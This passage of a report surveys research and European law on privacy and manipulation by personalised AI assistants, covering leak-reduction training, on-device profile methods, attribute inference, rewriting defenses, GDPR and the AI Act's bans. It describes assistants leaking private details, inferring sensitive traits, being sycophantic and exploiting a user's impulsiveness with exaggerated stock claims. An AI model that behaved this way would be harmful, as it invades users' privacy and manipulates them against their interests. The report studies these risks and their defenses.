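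For their own method, the researchers had 599 people compare pairs of responses, mark leaks and omissions, and explain their choices. During training, an AI judge read these explanations before comparing the model's new responses to the same task. The researchers also penalised very short replies, because an almost empty message leaks nothing. The training reduced Qwen3-8B's leaks to 41.2% and raised its omissions only to 48.8%. Nemotron 3 Nano, the best of the small models, went from 19.1% clean responses to 32.6%, still far below GPT-5.5 without special training.

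The comparison favours their method somewhat, since they trained and tested it on the same kind of task. Annotators also disagreed about what counts as a leak, with pairs giving the same answer 78% of the time. Training can make a model follow a common view of privacy, but some users will want their assistant to share more than that, and others less.

*It Takes Two* (2026) instead trains a model towards two separate goals, keeping useful information and disclosing as little as possible. All these methods change the model's parameters. *PrivAct* (2026) points out that outsiders can't do that to a closed model, so the company has to do it for them. The company also has to recheck the model after any later training, since Goel and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning could damage a model's judgement about privacy.

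### Keeping the profile on the user's device

Training an assistant to write discreet emails doesn't stop the company that runs it from holding the user's information. A user could avoid this by running a model on their own phone or laptop, but a model small enough to run there usually gives worse answers.

*Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi, 2026) describes a way to combine a small model on the user's device with a large one on the company's servers. The large model receives the question but not the user's profile, and drafts the answer ten tokens at a time. The small model has access to the profile and checks each token. If it gives a token less than a twentieth of the probability of its own first choice, it substitutes that choice, discards the rest of the draft and sends the corrected text back for the large model to continue. In one example, a student asks how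 to cope with academic failure. The large model begins with a generic sentence, and the small model's corrections steer the answer towards the student's earlier successes and heavy course load.

Salemi tested the method on personal questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, with another model scoring the answers from 0 to 1. Using Qwen models, the large model scored 0.424 without the user's profile and 0.492 with it, and the combined method scored 0.462. The method therefore kept about 56% of the improvement from personalisation with Qwen, and it kept 43% with Google's Gemma models. These figures are more informative than the one Salemi stresses, that the method keeps over 90% of the quality possible with the full profile, because the large Qwen model already reaches 86% of that quality with no personal information.

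To test privacy, Salemi had a stronger model play a company trying to learn about its users. The model saw a user's question and the answer, and had to pick the user's occupation, religion or another attribute from five options. It was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 55% when it saw only the question, 100% when it saw the full profile, and 20% for random guessing. The method itself revealed very little more, and the 3.5-point difference is seven cases out of 200, which could be chance. But the question alone revealed a lot, and Salemi advises people who want to hide these attributes not to use a model on a company's servers.

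The test may also have been too easy to pass. A real server would have a record of which of its words the device had rejected, which could provide further clues. A company could combine hundreds of questions from the same person, while the test used only one.

The method is slow, averaging 23.6 seconds per answer, and it doesn't yet work with GPT or Gemini because their interfaces don't let another program edit a half-finished reply. Larger models on either side improved the answers, but a better server model could presumably also infer more from the question.

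### What users can do themselves

Users can leave clues about themselves out of what they type only if they notice them. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 people in the United States short texts, each of which allowed a model to infer one attribute of the writer. Participants recognised the right attribute 48% of the time, while random guessing would have been right 40% of the time. They did best with location (67%) and worst with occupation (21%). People who used chatbots more often did no better.

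The researchers then named the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. One person tried to hide that the writer was a taxi driver by changing a phrase about driving people around to one about giving them rides. This kind of paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least successful, because it usually kept the clue. Vaguer or more general words worked better, as when someone replaced "MBA" with "my degree". Participants knew which attribute to hide, so people who have to work that out for themselves would probably do worse.

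Someone who words a comment to strangers vaguely loses little by it, but someone who wants career advice from an assistant may need to tell it details such as an MBA.

Software can do the rewriting instead. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used one model to identify the words that revealed a personal attribute, and another to explain the inference and rewrite the text to block it. The table shows how often two other models then correctly guessed the writer's attributes in a set of artificial profiles.

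| Text | GPT-3.5 guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 68% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 32% | 42% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 32% | 35% |

The stronger rewriter protected better against the stronger guesser. In a related test, it also preserved the text's meaning and readability better, scoring 87 out of 100 compared with 81. But Gemini still guessed more than GPT-3.5 from the same rewritten text. A user can rewrite a message only before sending it, and the models that read it later will keep improving.

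The same paper describes adding a string of text that makes a model refuse to guess, which reduced accuracy to below 7% on several open models. Finding such a string requires access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers could not tune one for GPT or Gemini.

### Which safeguards limit manipulation

Most of these safeguards protect only privacy. They limit where information goes, but don't stop an assistant from influencing the user with information it already has.

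Keeping information from a company prevents manipulation that depends on it, since a shop can't target a customer's impulsiveness if it never learns that the customer is impulsive. But very little of the persuasive effect in the large British experiment came from personalisation, so removing the user model would have left most of the effect. Privacy safeguards might prevent more manipulation if future models get better at using long user histories.

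Safeguards against sycophancy address manipulation more directly, but so far they are among the least effective. Headings hardly changed sycophancy, and reflection reversed less than half of the damage. The strict similarity filter greatly reduced sycophancy, but only by also discarding nearly all the helpful memories.

The effect of reflection also depends on the assistant's goal. A model trying to sell a coat may correctly decide that a customer's impulsiveness is a reason to mention that stock is low. Changing what training rewards would address the cause, but only the company can do that.

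Showing people what an assistant assumes about them, as the experimental dashboard of inferred traits does, could help them notice a slanted answer. But awareness alone may not be enough to protect them, since labels and advance warnings in the shopping experiment did little to stop people from choosing sponsored products.

### European law on profiling and sensitive inferences

Users can't check most of what a company does with their information, which is one reason for legal limits. The GDPR defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, interests, behaviour or finances. A user model that an assistant builds from someone's chats will usually fit this definition.

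The law allows profiling under certain conditions. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract with the user. It also needs a specific purpose, and it may use only the data that this purpose requires. People can ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. If they object to profiling for direct marketing, the company has to stop.

Stricter rules apply to data that reveals details such as a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Companies may use such data only under a few exceptions, and for an assistant the most obvious one is the user's explicit consent.

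These rules can cover inferences too. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which a public website could name an official's partner. It held that a partner's name counts as sensitive data because it can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the protection applies even if the information revealed is wrong. By this reasoning, an assistant's guess that a user is pregnant could be sensitive data whether or not she is.

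These rules are harder to apply to a guess that exists only in a model's activations. The company may not know that the model has made the guess, and can't easily correct it or include it in a copy of the user's data. Reading the rules very broadly would also make assistants tiresome to use. Almost any conversation can reveal something about health or politics, so an assistant might have to ask for explicit consent before suggesting a recipe with rice flour.

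Rules like these may also be why Google doesn't offer Gemini's personalisation from Gmail and Photos in the European Economic Area.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. This restriction could apply to an assistant that rejects job applicants, but probably not to one that leaves consulting off a list of side jobs. National data-protection authorities enforce the law, and for the most serious breaches they can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

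### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The GDPR regulates what companies do with data, so an assistant could manipulate someone without breaking it. The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation directly, through two bans that have applied since 2 February 2025.

One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

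These conditions exclude much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. If a shopping assistant exaggerates how fast a coat is selling and an impulsive woman buys it, the harm is probably too small to be significant. If it did this every evening until she was deep in debt, the harm might be significant, and the Act's preamble recognises that harm can build up over time. But the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably wouldn't protect her, because impulsiveness isn't an age, disability or social situation. The same goes for many other weaknesses a user model might reveal, such as grief or a tendency to trust experts.

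EU consumer law bans some practices, such as falsely claiming that a product will be available only for a very limited time, without requiring a regulator to prove significant harm.

The slanted answer about rent control is even less likely to fall under the AI Act's bans. The bans cover effects as well as aims, so a company can break them without meaning to cause harm. But the technique has to be subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and lawyers could dispute whether "purposefully" describes a tendency that a model picked up in training. It would also be hard to show that a one-sided view of housing policy had done anyone significant harm.

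The bans take little away from users, because few people want an assistant that distorts their decisions and harms them. The preamble says that lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself, and that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as therapy.

Since August 2025, companies that break the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the bans. Where one company makes both the model and the assistant, as with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the European Commission's AI Office can also supervise the assistant.

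A regulator would still have to find the manipulation among answers that differ from user to user. More capable models could help by posing as hundreds of customers who differ only in how impulsive they seem, so that investigators could compare the replies. The comparison might show that an assistant targets impulsive people, but the regulator would also need evidence that the targeting had caused significant harm or was likely to.
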